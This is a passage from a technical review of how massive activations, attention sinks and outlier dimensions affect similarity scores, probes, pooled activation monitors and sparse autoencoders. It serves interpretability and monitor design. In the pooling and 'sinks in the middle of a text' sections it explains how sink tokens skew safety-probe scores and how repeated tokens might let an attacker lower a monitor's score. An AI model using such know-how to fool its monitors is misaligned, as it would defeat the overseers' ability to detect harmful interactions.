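Sun, Chen and colleagues argue that massive activations give attention an implicit bias, like the learned constant that a linear layer adds regardless of its input. In LLaMA2-7B, they found that the sink tokens contribute nearly the same vector to the attention output at every position. They also trained a small GPT-2 model in which each head had an extra learned key and value that didn't correspond to any token. It performed as well as the standard model and developed no massive activations.

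**Compression.** In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) note that a few directions account for most of a text's activations in the middle layers. They suggest that models use massive activations to cause this compression, and that models first mix information between tokens, then compress it, then refine it for the prediction.

Shi and colleagues attribute the attention sink to a collapse that happens before attention, in which the first token's vector becomes the same for every input. Its key is then the same too, which produces the sink. On this view, the softmax constraint is not the root cause.

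**Outliers can damp gradients.** A token that many others attend to receives training signals (gradients) from all of them. The derivative of RMSNorm contains a factor of one over the root-mean-square, so a very long vector damps those signals. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* tests this idea, which comes from *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026), by removing large coordinates one after another. As predicted, the gradient varied inversely with the length of the whole vector, and no single coordinate had a special effect.

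Some of these accounts are compatible. The first two are nearly the same, because a value vector close to zero is hard to tell apart from a small constant contribution, and the extra key and value in the GPT-2 experiment could serve either purpose. But the accounts imply different effects of changing the architecture, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models that test these predictions. In the table, the sink ratio is roughly the share of heads that put much of their attention on a sink token.

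| 7-billion-parameter model trained from scratch | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization at the output of each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalization replaced by a bounded function of each coordinate | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| A gate on each head, computed from the current vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| A gate on each head, the same for every input | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
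| Trained to predict only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The second and third rows have many sinks but only modest spikes, so heads can form sinks without massive activations. In the last row, the spikes are ten times larger than usual, but most of the sinks are gone. These results count against the collapse account as a general explanation of sinks, though the account may correctly describe how sinks arise in standard models.

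The gate results are the best evidence that sinks give heads a resting place for their attention. A gate is a learned multiplier that can turn a head's output down. A gate that depends on the current vector can switch the head off when it has nothing to add, and with such gates both sinks and spikes nearly vanish. A gate that is the same for every input does not help much. Heads seem to need an off switch that responds to the input, and the sink provides one in models that have no other. The last row suggests that this need depends on context length. Sun, Canziani and colleagues think sinks let a head ignore distant tokens and concentrate on nearby ones, which matters less for a model that always predicts from a long context.

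The evidence for compression looks strong at first. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first feed-forward part of Llama 3 8B writes to the first token, the massive activation did not form. The sinks disappeared, and so did the compression. But part of this is arithmetic. Stack the token vectors of a text into a table, and let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the summed squared lengths of the others. The paper proves that the strongest single direction accounts for at least

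(M + αR) / (M + R)

of the total, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how far the other tokens point along the first one. Suppose the first token has length 100 and 999 others have length 1. Then one direction accounts for at least 91% of the total even if α is zero and the 999 others are as varied as they can be. In the middle layers the measured αR is small compared with M. The result therefore describes the table as a whole, and most of it would go away if one dropped the first row. It does not show that the vectors of ordinary tokens, which an interpreter cares about most, have become simpler. The models in the table above also predict text equally well with spikes 7 to 25 times smaller, so a model does not seem to need compression from this source.

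The Llama 3 experiment shows that a finished model relies on its spike, even if a model built differently would not have needed one. Shi and colleagues found similar evidence when they zeroed the first token's coordinates before each attention layer in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, starting with those with the largest normalization gains. With 10% of the coordinates zeroed, average accuracy on five benchmarks rose slightly, from 64.4 to 64.9. With all of them zeroed, it fell to 37.9. When the model was fine-tuned with all of them zeroed from the start, it reached 62.2, so it could learn to do without most of what the sink had provided.

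### Do massive activations carry information about the input?

If a model fails when a value is set to zero, the model depends on that value. The value may still carry no information about the text, because a model can also fail when it loses a constant. To test whether it does, one has to replace the value with its average, which removes only the variation.

Sun, Chen and colleagues did both, at the layer where the massive activations first appear:

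| | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Massive activations set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Massive activations set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

The values are indispensable, and their variation is worthless to the model. The same contrast held in CLIP, a vision model.

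Chen, Lee and colleagues went further and replaced the whole token. They cleared the sink tokens' vectors after the spike had formed, gave the later attention layers fixed keys and values in their place, and put a fixed vector back into the residual stream near the end. Without rounding, LLaMA2-7B's accuracy on eight tasks stayed at 62.44, and its perplexity rose from 5.47 to 5.48. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell by about one point, from 66.89 to 65.84, so the fixed vectors do not quite replace the sink tokens in that model.

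Massive activations always have about the same size, but their location can depend on the text. In LLaMA2-7B, one appears at the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-70B, Sun, Chen and colleagues found them on some numbers, but only in certain contexts such as dates. A detector that reads one of these coordinates could therefore pick up where a sentence ends or whether a text contains a date.

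### Do outlier dimensions?

The evidence here is older and comes mostly from BERT and its relatives. Kovaleva and colleagues switched off outlier dimensions by zeroing their gain and bias in the normalization that ends each layer. In RoBERTa, switching off just two of them raised the loss on predicting hidden words from 1.99 to 7.85, while switching off two random dimensions raised it to 2.00.

In fine-tuned BERT, the damage depended on the task. These are the changes in score, in points:

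| Dimension switched off | Sentence similarity (STS-B) | Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | Inference (MNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 308 | −23.4 | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| 381 | −4.4 | −22.2 | −13.7 |
| Both | −44.1 | −32.3 | −27.9 |
| Both, before fine-tuning | −1.6 | −2.9 | −1.4 |

The last row shows that, with fine-tuning, the model can learn to get most of what the two dimensions supply from elsewhere. But all of these experiments set the dimensions to zero, which removes both any constant they supply and any information they carry, so the results cannot show which loss matters. The difference between tasks suggests that information is lost, but does not settle the question, because tasks could also differ in how much a missing constant hurts performance.

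In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) ran BERT on Wikipedia text and compared the size of the values in outlier dimensions 308 and 381 with how often each token occurs in data like BERT's training data. The correlation was much higher than for random dimensions, and it remained when they left out the special markers that open and close each input. So these dimensions carry at least some information about the token, namely how common it is.

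Dimension 381 correlates most strongly with frequency in layers 4 to 6, where switching it off also does the most harm. Dimension 308 correlates most strongly with frequency in the first layers, but switching it off hurts word prediction most in the last ones, so it must contribute something besides frequency.

BERT predicted common tokens more often and rare ones less often when both dimensions were switched off. Yu and colleagues saw a similar shift after removing the single weight behind Llama-7B's massive activation. The probability of "the" roughly doubled, and that of a comma rose about tenfold. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81%, while the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9%. Without its outliers, a model seems to predict words that are likely in any context. This happens for both kinds of outlier, so it is not evidence that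 the lost values held information about the text.

Many of BERT's attention heads attend mainly to the special markers and punctuation. Puccetti and colleagues found that removing the two dimensions also removes this pattern. Outlier dimensions in BERT therefore contribute to the behaviour that massive activations support in later models.

The most direct evidence that outlier dimensions carry information about the input comes from fine-tuned models. Rudman and colleagues (2023) found that a single outlier dimension can be enough to solve the task a model was fine-tuned on, which would be impossible if its value were the same for every input. However, fine-tuning on one task may have added this information to a dimension that was already large, so the same dimension may be less informative in a general-purpose model.

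LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model that generates text by filling in masked tokens over several steps, is at the other extreme. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes one coordinate that is large at every position, up to five times as large as the next outlier, and compares it to a learned constant. Zeroing this coordinate makes the model repeat itself endlessly, whereas zeroing the largest coordinate of Llama-3.1-8B reduces accuracy only a little. The term "outlier dimension" evidently covers coordinates with very different roles, from near-constants to readable signals.

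### What an interpreter can discard

In the standard language models where researchers have tested this, one can replace massive activations with their mean, or leave sink tokens out of the data for a probe or autoencoder, and lose almost no information about the text. This applies only to sink tokens. Coordinate 2533 of LLaMA2-7B has ordinary values on ordinary tokens, and there is no reason to think those values are uninformative. Zeroing massive activations in a running model, for instance to see what a monitor would do without them, is a bad idea because it would substantially change what the later layers compute.

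Outlier dimensions need more caution. Subtracting their mean removes no information, because it shifts every token's activation by the same constant, but their variation across tokens should be kept until a test shows that it is useless. The obvious test is to fix the dimension at its mean over all tokens, run the model, and compare the loss with the original. This test settled the same question for massive activations. Probes need a separate check, because the variation may help a probe without affecting the model's loss, or affect the loss without being relevant to what the probe is meant to detect.

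## How do outliers distort similarity scores, probes and pooled activations?

Outliers easily distort cosine similarity and averages over tokens, because larger values count for more in both. A linear probe is less vulnerable because training can give an outlier coordinate a small weight, though whether it does depends on the training method.

### Cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It runs from −1 to 1, and researchers use it to judge whether two activations represent similar things.

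Take two unrelated vectors with 4,096 coordinates, all drawn independently with mean 0 and variance 1. The products of their coordinates mostly cancel, so the cosine is close to 0. Now set one coordinate to 60 in both vectors. This adds 3,600 to the dot product and to each squared length:

cosine ≈ 3,600 / (3,600 + 4,095) ≈ 0.47

A single shared coordinate makes unrelated vectors look related.

If the outlier is 60 in every vector, it does limited harm. When the other coordinates have a cosine of ρ, the full vectors have a cosine of about 0.47 + 0.53ρ, so more similar pairs still score higher. If the outlier varies between vectors, the scores no longer rank pairs reliably. For example, if it is 60 in some vectors and −60 in others, unrelated pairs score about 0.47 when the signs match and about −0.47 when they differ.

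Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured both effects in four older language models whose activations have 768 coordinates. They calculated how much each coordinate contributed to the average cosine similarity across 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens. They then removed the largest contributors, recomputed the cosines, and checked how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones explained (r²).

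| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the top coordinate | r² without the top coordinate | r² without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.12 | 0.15 |

In BERT, a single coordinate determined almost all of the cosine similarity between tokens. But in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity hardly changed the models' predictions.

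The dominant coordinates respond strongly to full stops and to the first position. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two tokens in first position have an average cosine similarity above 0.99, whatever the tokens are. At other positions, the average is 0.62 in GPT-2 and 0.56 in RoBERTa.

Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardization, which subtracts each coordinate's mean over a sample of text and divides by its standard deviation. (Whitening also removes correlations between coordinates.) They tested standardization by comparing cosines between word vectors with people's ratings of how similar the words are. Standardizing improved agreement with the ratings in every layer except the early layers of BERT. Subtracting the mean alone helped little in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outlier coordinates also vary a lot.

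Standardization suits outlier dimensions better than massive activations. In the earlier example of a coordinate that is 2,500 on one token out of 4,096, the standard deviation was 39, so the standardized value on that token is still 64. On ordinary tokens, dividing by 39 shrinks the coordinate's variation to almost nothing. This is a calculation from the formula, not an experimental result, but it suggests leaving sink tokens out when computing the means and standard deviations.

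One can also compare the ranks of the coordinates instead of their values. The shared 60 then counts only as the highest of 4,096 ranks and raises the correlation between the two vectors by less than 0.001. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) tested when rank comparison works better than cosine, using 19 models that turn sentences into vectors and seven datasets of labelled sentence pairs.

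The best predictor of whether an alternative would beat cosine was the share of total variance in the most variable coordinate. In the ten models where this share was below 1%, no alternative beat cosine by a useful margin. In the other nine, cosine's correlation with the labels averaged 0.324, and comparing ranks instead raised that average by 0.053. GPT-2 was the extreme case, with 41% of the variance in one coordinate and an average cosine of 0.996 between random sentences.

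In those nine models, removing the ten directions of greatest variance helped cosine more than switching to ranks did. It raised the correlation to 0.417, whereas removing ten random directions had little effect. But removing the top ten directions made cosine slightly worse in the other ten models, so it is not a safe default. Most of those ten models were trained to compare sentences. Plain language models, whose activations interpretability researchers usually study, are mostly in the group where cosine does badly.

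### What a linear probe can and cannot correct

A linear probe's score is w · x + b. Suppose one multiplies every coordinate by its own non-zero factor, so that x becomes Dx, where D is a diagonal matrix of the factors. The weights D⁻¹w then give exactly the old score:

(D⁻¹w) · (Dx) = w · x

Rescaling activation dimensions by nonzero factors does not change which classifiers a linear probe can represent, because the probe's weights can be rescaled to compensate. The same holds for multiplying the activations by any invertible matrix, and the bias b can absorb the subtraction of a mean. An outlier therefore cannot make information inaccessible to linear probes as a class, and rescaling cannot add information. Rescaling only affects which of the possible classifiers training finds.

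Probes can rely too much on outlier coordinates, partly because most training methods penalise large squared weights. Suppose two coordinates both separate the classes, one by a gap of 60 and the other by a gap of 1. To move the score by 1, the probe needs a weight of 1/60 on the first or 1 on the second, and the penalty for the second is 3,600 times as large. A heavily penalised probe will therefore rely on the outlier coordinate even if the other is a more reliable sign of the property. The same penalty setting also has different effects in different models, since the typical size of activations varies so much between them.

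The length of training also affects a probe's weights. The loss has about 3,600 times more curvature along the weight for a coordinate of size 60 than along the weight for a coordinate of size 1. In plain gradient descent, the largest curvature limits the step size, so the other weights may still be far from their best values when training stops. Kramár and colleagues train their probes with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight and should reduce this problem.

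A difference-in-means probe has no training that could correct for scale. Its weights are the average activation of the positive examples minus the average activation of the negative ones. Suppose the property shifts one ordinary coordinate by 1, and an unrelated outlier coordinate has a standard deviation of 50. With 100 examples per class, chance alone makes the outlier's two class averages differ, typically by

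50 × √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 7

The probe then gives the irrelevant coordinate a weight of about 7 and the relevant one a weight of about 1. On a new example, the irrelevant coordinate adds noise of about 7 × 50 = 350 to the score, compared with a signal of 1. Standardizing the coordinates first reduces the chance difference from 7 to 0.14. Matched pairs also help if the outlier has the same value in both examples, because subtracting one example from the other cancels it.

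### How real probes cope

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much probes depend on the direction that outliers dominate. This is the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which the activations vary most. They trained probes on the full activations, on the activations without PC1, and on PC1 alone. The probes classified texts by sentiment, news topic or emotion, using activations averaged over up to 64 tokens. The accuracies below are averages over four datasets, for five of the eight models.

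| Model | PC1 share of variance | Full activations | Without PC1 | PC1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 38.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 83.9% | 83.9% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 86.4% | 86.4% | 38.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9% | 86.2% | 86.3% | 38.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 86.4% | 86.6% | 39.8% |

Removing PC1 changed the average accuracy by less than 0.2 points in all eight models. Probes using only PC1 did little better than guessing, which would give about 35% if all classes were equally common. So the dominant direction was neither necessary for these probes nor harmful to them. But the conditions were favourable, with up to 2,000 training examples per class and a penalty chosen by cross-validation. The result is weak evidence about difference-in-means probes or probes trained on a few dozen examples.

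PC1 also matters more for some other targets. When Delisle and Tan predicted the logarithm of a token's position from Gemma-2-9B's activations, they explained 97% of the variance with PC1 and 68% without it.

The evidence is less direct for difference-in-means probes. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared them with logistic regression, the usual kind of trained linear probe, on Llama-3.1-8B. They standardized the activations only for logistic regression. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Logistic regression reached 0.774 and difference in means 0.737 at recognising high-stakes conversations, where a wrong answer could do harm. A difference-in-means probe did best on sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false claim, at 0.879.

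The raw method therefore didn't collapse as it does in the worked example. But the high-stakes and sycophancy probes had well over 1,000 examples per class, and Bajwa and Poesio left out the tokens most likely to be sinks. The estimator and the standardization also changed together, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of scale.

A clearer case of large values distorting an average comes from steering, which adds a direction to a running model's activations to change its behaviour. Researchers often build the direction by averaging difference vectors between examples. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) reports that for one concept in Gemma 3 27B, a few of these vectors were about ten times longer than the rest and dominated the average. Scaling every difference vector to length 1 before averaging improved steering for 12 of 20 concepts, by up to 6.5 points, and no concept lost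 more than one point. The lengths varied less in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.3 70B, and the paper recommends ordinary averaging for those models.

Gemma 3 27B also had the largest activations in the survey of open models described earlier. This is consistent with massive activations having produced the long vectors, but it does not show that they did.

### Averaging over tokens

A monitor has to turn the activations of many tokens into one score. Suppose it averages them, and one sink token has a value of 10,000 in a coordinate where the other tokens are close to zero. The average over T tokens is about 10,000/T, which is 100 for a prompt of 100 tokens and 1 for a prompt of 10,000. Since a sink's value hardly changes from text to text, the averaged coordinate in effect measures prompt length.

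A probe can use this as a shortcut if the harmful prompts in its training data are longer or shorter than the harmless ones. Even if their lengths match, the probe can fail on prompts of a different length. Suppose it gives the coordinate a weight of 0.05 and every training prompt has 100 tokens. The coordinate then adds 5 to every score, and the constant b compensates. On a prompt of 10,000 tokens the coordinate adds only 0.05, so the score is about 5 too low, enough to turn a probability of 50% into less than 1%.

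Standardizing the averaged vectors does not solve this. If the training prompts had between 90 and 110 tokens, the coordinate's standard deviation would be about 6, and the long prompt would lie about 17 standard deviations below the mean.

A linear probe gives the same result whether it averages activations or scores, because the average of w · x + b over all tokens equals w · (average x) + b. The order matters only if a nonlinear step comes before the averaging. For example, if a sigmoid maps each token's score to between 0 and 1 before averaging, no token can shift the result by more than 1/T, where T is the number of tokens.

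These effects follow from the formulas, and it is not clear how often they cause trouble in practice. Kramár and colleagues did find that probes trained on short prompts generalize poorly to long ones. This could happen because the sink's contribution shrinks as the prompt gets longer, or because a long text dilutes a short harmful passage.

A sink token affects other ways of combining tokens differently. In the table, s is a linear probe's score for the sink token.

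| Pooling rule | Effect of the sink token |
|---|---|
| Last token only | None, unless the last token is itself a sink |
| Mean over T tokens | Adds s/T |
| Mean over each window of M tokens, then the maximum | Adds s/M to every window that contains the sink |
| Moving average that gives each new token half the weight, then the maximum | Adds s/2 at the sink, and half as much at each later token |
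| Maximum | Determines the result if s is the highest score |
| Attention (weighted mean with learned weights) | Anything from none to almost complete control |

Another weakness of the moving average is that, in the version Kramár and colleagues describe, the probe is trained with a plain mean and the moving average is applied only in use. The sink contributes only s/T during training, so training does little to keep s small, but it contributes s/2 in use.

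A probe trained with max pooling can easily learn to ignore a sink. A weight of −0.001 on the coordinate where the sink has value 10,000 lowers the sink's score by 10 and barely affects ordinary tokens. Attention pooling is more sensitive because it exponentiates the scores. An entry of 0.01 at that coordinate in the learned query multiplies the sink's weight by e¹⁰⁰ before normalization, so the average consists almost entirely of the sink, while an entry of −0.01 effectively removes the sink. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) reports that softmax pooling often concentrated on a single token, and that plain averaging also did poorly. A sink could explain both results, but so could many other uninformative tokens.

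### What published monitors do

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared six pooling rules for probes on Llama-3.3-70B. The probes read the residual stream before normalization, so a massive activation would reach them at full size. On test conversations quite unlike the synthetic training data, attention pooling, a softmax-weighted average and the plain mean did best, with small differences between them, while the last-token probe did consistently poorly. Any attention sinks present therefore did not stop the plain mean from working.

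Bajwa and Poesio trained on the same data but left out template tokens, the fixed markers that a chat format puts around each message, because these diluted the signal. Template tokens made up 53% of the tokens in a training example. Averaging scores again beat reading only the last token, with an AUROC of 0.774 against 0.69. For sycophancy, reading only the last token worked better, because the word that reveals whether the model agrees usually comes at the end of the reply. In both studies, the best rule seems to depend mainly on where the relevant information is.

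*Latent Undertow* (2026) shows that a typo can also break a probe that reads only the affected token, for reasons unrelated to sinks. The typo sharply rotates the activation at that token, but the effect fades within a few tokens, so reading slightly later fixes the probe.

Anthropic's production probe averages its scores over a sliding window of M tokens. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that without this averaging, one token with a "spuriously high activation" could flag a whole exchange. Averaging divides the spike by M, which may not be enough for a massive activation. An attention sink with an activation of 10,000 and a probe weight of 0.01 still adds 2.5 to the score over a 40-token window. The pooling formulas from Cunningham's and Kramár's groups do not exclude the first token. Whether this matters depends on how large the sink activations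 are in Claude and Gemini, and on whether the probes already learned to ignore them during training.

Vision models offer a more direct test of removing the sinks. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that masking tokens with massive activations and related artifact tokens in CLIP's final layer improved image retrieval. The same masking slightly raised classification accuracy in CLIP and DINOv2, another vision model. These models combine information from many image patches into one vector, much as a pooled probe does with words, but the benefit may not carry over to text monitors.

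### Sinks in the middle of a text

In some models, skipping the first token leaves other sinks in place. Delisle and Tan measured the effect of skipping it by recomputing the PC1 share without certain tokens, on contexts of up to 128 tokens.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
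| Llama-3.1-8B, no beginning-of-sequence token | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Skipping the first position works for GPT-2 and for Llama in its default setting. It fails for Llama when the text lacks the beginning-of-sequence token, and it hardly helps for Pythia or Qwen2.5.

The position of a sink can also depend on where the beginning-of-sequence token is in the input. *House of Cards* (2024) tested this in Mistral-7B by inserting the token at different places in a text. Without the token, the massive activation was on the first full stop. With the token at the start, the massive activation was on the token instead. When the token came after the full stop, both had a massive activation. A pipeline that joins several documents, each with its own beginning-of-sequence token, could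 therefore create several sinks in one input.

Users can create attention sinks with ordinary words. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when a word such as "the" repeats many times, the repetitions receive about as much attention as the first token normally does. They also have unusually long activation vectors, and switching off the neurons that lengthen the first token's vector shortens theirs too. If a monitor averages activations, a hundred such tokens would shift the average about a hundred times as much as one. An attacker might use this to lower the monitor's score, though the paper covers the model's behaviour, not monitors.

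Fine-tuning can also add sinks. Anand, Cappellazzo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs*, fine-tuned Llama models to transcribe speech from audio and video. During fine-tuning, new sinks appeared at tokens present in every training example, such as the markers around the audio and parts of the instruction. These sinks had massive activations in the same coordinates as the first token, and their vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as its vector. When the researchers turned an ordinary token's vector towards the first token's, the ordinary token became a sink too. Chat templates also repeat the same tokens in every example, so it is worth checking the fine-tuned model for sinks, even if its largest activation is barely different from the base model's.

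Because sinks can move, filtering tokens by the length of their vectors is more reliable than skipping a fixed position. In an early layer of Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan removed activations more than five times as long as the median. This discarded 0.8% of the tokens, about one per context, and reduced PC1's share of the variance from 99.7% to 2.9%. Filtering was less effective in Qwen2.5-7B, where their reconstruction errors imply that PC1 still holds at least 95% of the variance after a similar filter with a cutoff of ten times the median. In such a model, one would have to remove the PC1 direction itself, a step that barely reduced the performance of the text-classification probes.

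## Why do outlier dimensions leave dictionary features unused?

Training a sparse autoencoder often leaves some dictionary features dead, meaning they never activate on any input. Dead features waste memory and computation. They also leave fewer features to represent the data, so one feature may represent several unrelated things. Simon and colleagues put the share of dead features at 50 to 95% in many networks, especially in biology and vision.

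Dictionaries with the same architecture, settings and auxiliary losses had almost no dead features on GPT-2, but 72% of features were dead on the protein model AlphaFold3. Simon and colleagues trace most of this difference to constant-offset dimensions, which have a large mean and vary little from token to token.

### How an offset fixes features before training

Most of their experiments use TopK autoencoders, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained on OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4. The encoder computes a number for each feature i, its pre-activation:

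zᵢ = wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ

Here x is the activation vector, wᵢ holds the feature's encoder weights, b is a bias vector shared by all features, and cᵢ is a bias for this feature alone. ReLU sets negative pre-activations to zero. The autoencoder then keeps the k largest values, sets the rest to zero, and rebuilds x from the remaining features.

Before training, both biases are zero and each wᵢ is a random vector of length 1. If μ is the mean activation over all tokens, the pre-activation splits into two parts:

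zᵢ = wᵢ · μ + wᵢ · (x − μ)

The part wᵢ · μ is the same for every input. Only wᵢ · (x − μ) depends on the token.

Suppose one of 4,096 coordinates is 1,000 on every token, and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A feature with a weight of 0.01 on the large coordinate gets a constant 10 from it. The other coordinates add a varying part with a standard deviation of about 1, so the pre-activation is positive on practically every token. With a weight of −0.01, it is negative on practically every token. Random weights are typically about 0.016 in size here, so most features have pre-activations that are almost always positive or almost always negative.

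Features that are always negative are "dead by ReLU". Most always-positive features never activate either, because the k features with the largest constant part fill all k places on every token. These inactive positive features are "dead by TopK". The few features that do activate are of little use, since they activate on every token.

### Predicting how many features are dead

Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the offset with

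γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where σ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate across tokens and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. At random initialization, γ is nearly enough to calculate how many features are dead.

With d coordinates, the constant part wᵢ · μ is approximately normally distributed across features, with mean 0 and standard deviation ‖μ‖/√d. For any one feature, the varying part has a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√d across tokens. In a sample of N tokens, its largest value is roughly C standard deviations, where C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For 100,000 tokens, C is about 4.26. A feature is dead by ReLU if its constant part is so negative that even this largest value can't lift it above zero, that is, if wᵢ · μ < −C‖σ‖/√d. Dividing by the standard deviation of the constant part gives

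P(dead by ReLU) = Φ(−C/γ)

The number of coordinates cancels out, so we can compare models of different widths directly. The sample size has little effect, since C rises only from 3.7 to 4.8 as the sample grows from 10,000 to a million tokens.

For TopK, a feature has to rank among the top k of n features on at least one token. When γ is large, the threshold for this is almost the same on every token. It lies t = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n) standard deviations up in the distribution of constant parts, which gives

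P(dead by TopK) ≈ Φ(t − C/γ)

With k = 64 and n = 8,192, t is 2.42, and the formulas give:

| γ | Dead by ReLU | Never in the top 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0% | formula not accurate |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| Very large | 50% | 99.2% |

The last column includes features that are dead because of the ReLU. In the example with a coordinate of 1,000, γ is about 16, so only about 2% of the dictionary would be alive at the start.

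Simon and colleagues set γ directly in synthetic data and found that the number of dead features rose steadily with it. The result was the same whether they changed the mean or the variation, which is good evidence that the ratio itself is the cause. They also compared γ with death rates at initialization in 454 combinations of model and layer, from 19 language, vision, protein and genomic models. The Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly, was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK.

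The ReLU formula overestimates how many features are dead in some layers because real activations can have heavier tails than a normal distribution. In layer 29 of the protein model ESM3, the varying part typically reaches 8 standard deviations rather than 4.3, which is enough to activate some features that the formula counts as dead.

### Why training repairs the damage slowly

A dead feature contributes nothing to the output, so it gets no gradient and its weights do not change. It can become active again only if other parameters change.

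Features dead by TopK recover fairly quickly. The features that fire on every token first learn to reproduce the mean and then shrink, which lowers the threshold for the rest. On synthetic data with γ = 20, this took about 200,000 training steps. Features dead by ReLU depend on the shared bias b to recover, because the constant part disappears only when b reaches μ. When Simon and colleagues froze b, these features never recovered.

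The bias learns slowly when the offset is large. With γ up to 5, it reached 99% of the mean within about 200,000 steps. With γ of 30 or more, it had reached only 50 to 70% of the mean after 2 million steps, and 75 to 90% of features were still dead. One reason is that the bias must change by the full offset, while a tiny change in an encoder weight has a large effect because the weight is multiplied by the large input. Adam, a common optimizer, moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate per step. At a learning rate of 0.001, the highest in the study, 100,000 steps can move a coordinate of b by about 100. For comparison, the mean activation in AlphaFold3 has a length of about 80,000.

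The other reason is that features learn to reproduce the mean before the bias does. This removes most of the error that would have pushed the bias towards the mean.

Recovery therefore depends on the absolute length of the mean as well as on γ. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15 and start with about 98% of features dead, but the mean is 160 times longer in AlphaFold3. After the same amount of training, 98% of features were still dead in AlphaFold3, compared with 83% in ESM3.

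### Why revival methods help only partly

The usual remedy is an auxiliary loss called AuxK, which trains features that have not activated for a long time, typically 10 million tokens, to reproduce the error left by the rest of the autoencoder. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features were dead without any remedy. Only 7% were dead in their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million features, when they used AuxK and initialized each feature's encoder weights parallel to its dictionary direction.

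But AuxK also applies ReLU, so a feature with a negative pre-activation still gets no gradient. According to Simon and colleagues, AuxK helps mainly by preventing new deaths. While the features that reproduce the mean are shrinking, the pre-activations of some other active features fall below zero. In one layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, the share of features dead by TopK fell by 79 percentage points in this phase, while the share dead by ReLU rose by 76. AuxK can keep the pre-activations of such features above zero when γ is moderate. In layer 24 of ESM3, where γ is about 8, it reduced the share of features dead at the end of training from about 75% to 25%. When γ is above 30, most features dead by ReLU were dead from the start, and AuxK does little for them.

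"Ghost gradients", an older method that also sends a training signal to inactive features, did not fix the problem either. Simon and colleagues suspect that the signal is too weak because it shrinks exponentially as the pre-activation becomes more negative.

AuxK can work very well when offsets are not the problem. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) used it on text embeddings from Google's Gemini, and the number of dead features fell from 2,713 to 38 out of 9,216. But *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found that when only about 15 features could fire per input, many stayed inactive apart from occasional firing, despite an auxiliary loss. The paper attributes this to training settling on a poor solution. A high death rate therefore does not by itself show that an offset is the cause.

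Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes two measures that should reach the features AuxK misses. The first is to set each feature's bias cᵢ before training so that the feature fires at a chosen rate on sample data, which compensates for the feature's constant part. The second is to add a small penalty on features that don't fire, which gives them a gradient while they are inactive. Anthropic reports that the penalty was extremely helpful and considers the initialization important, but did not test every choice separately.

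### Subtracting the mean

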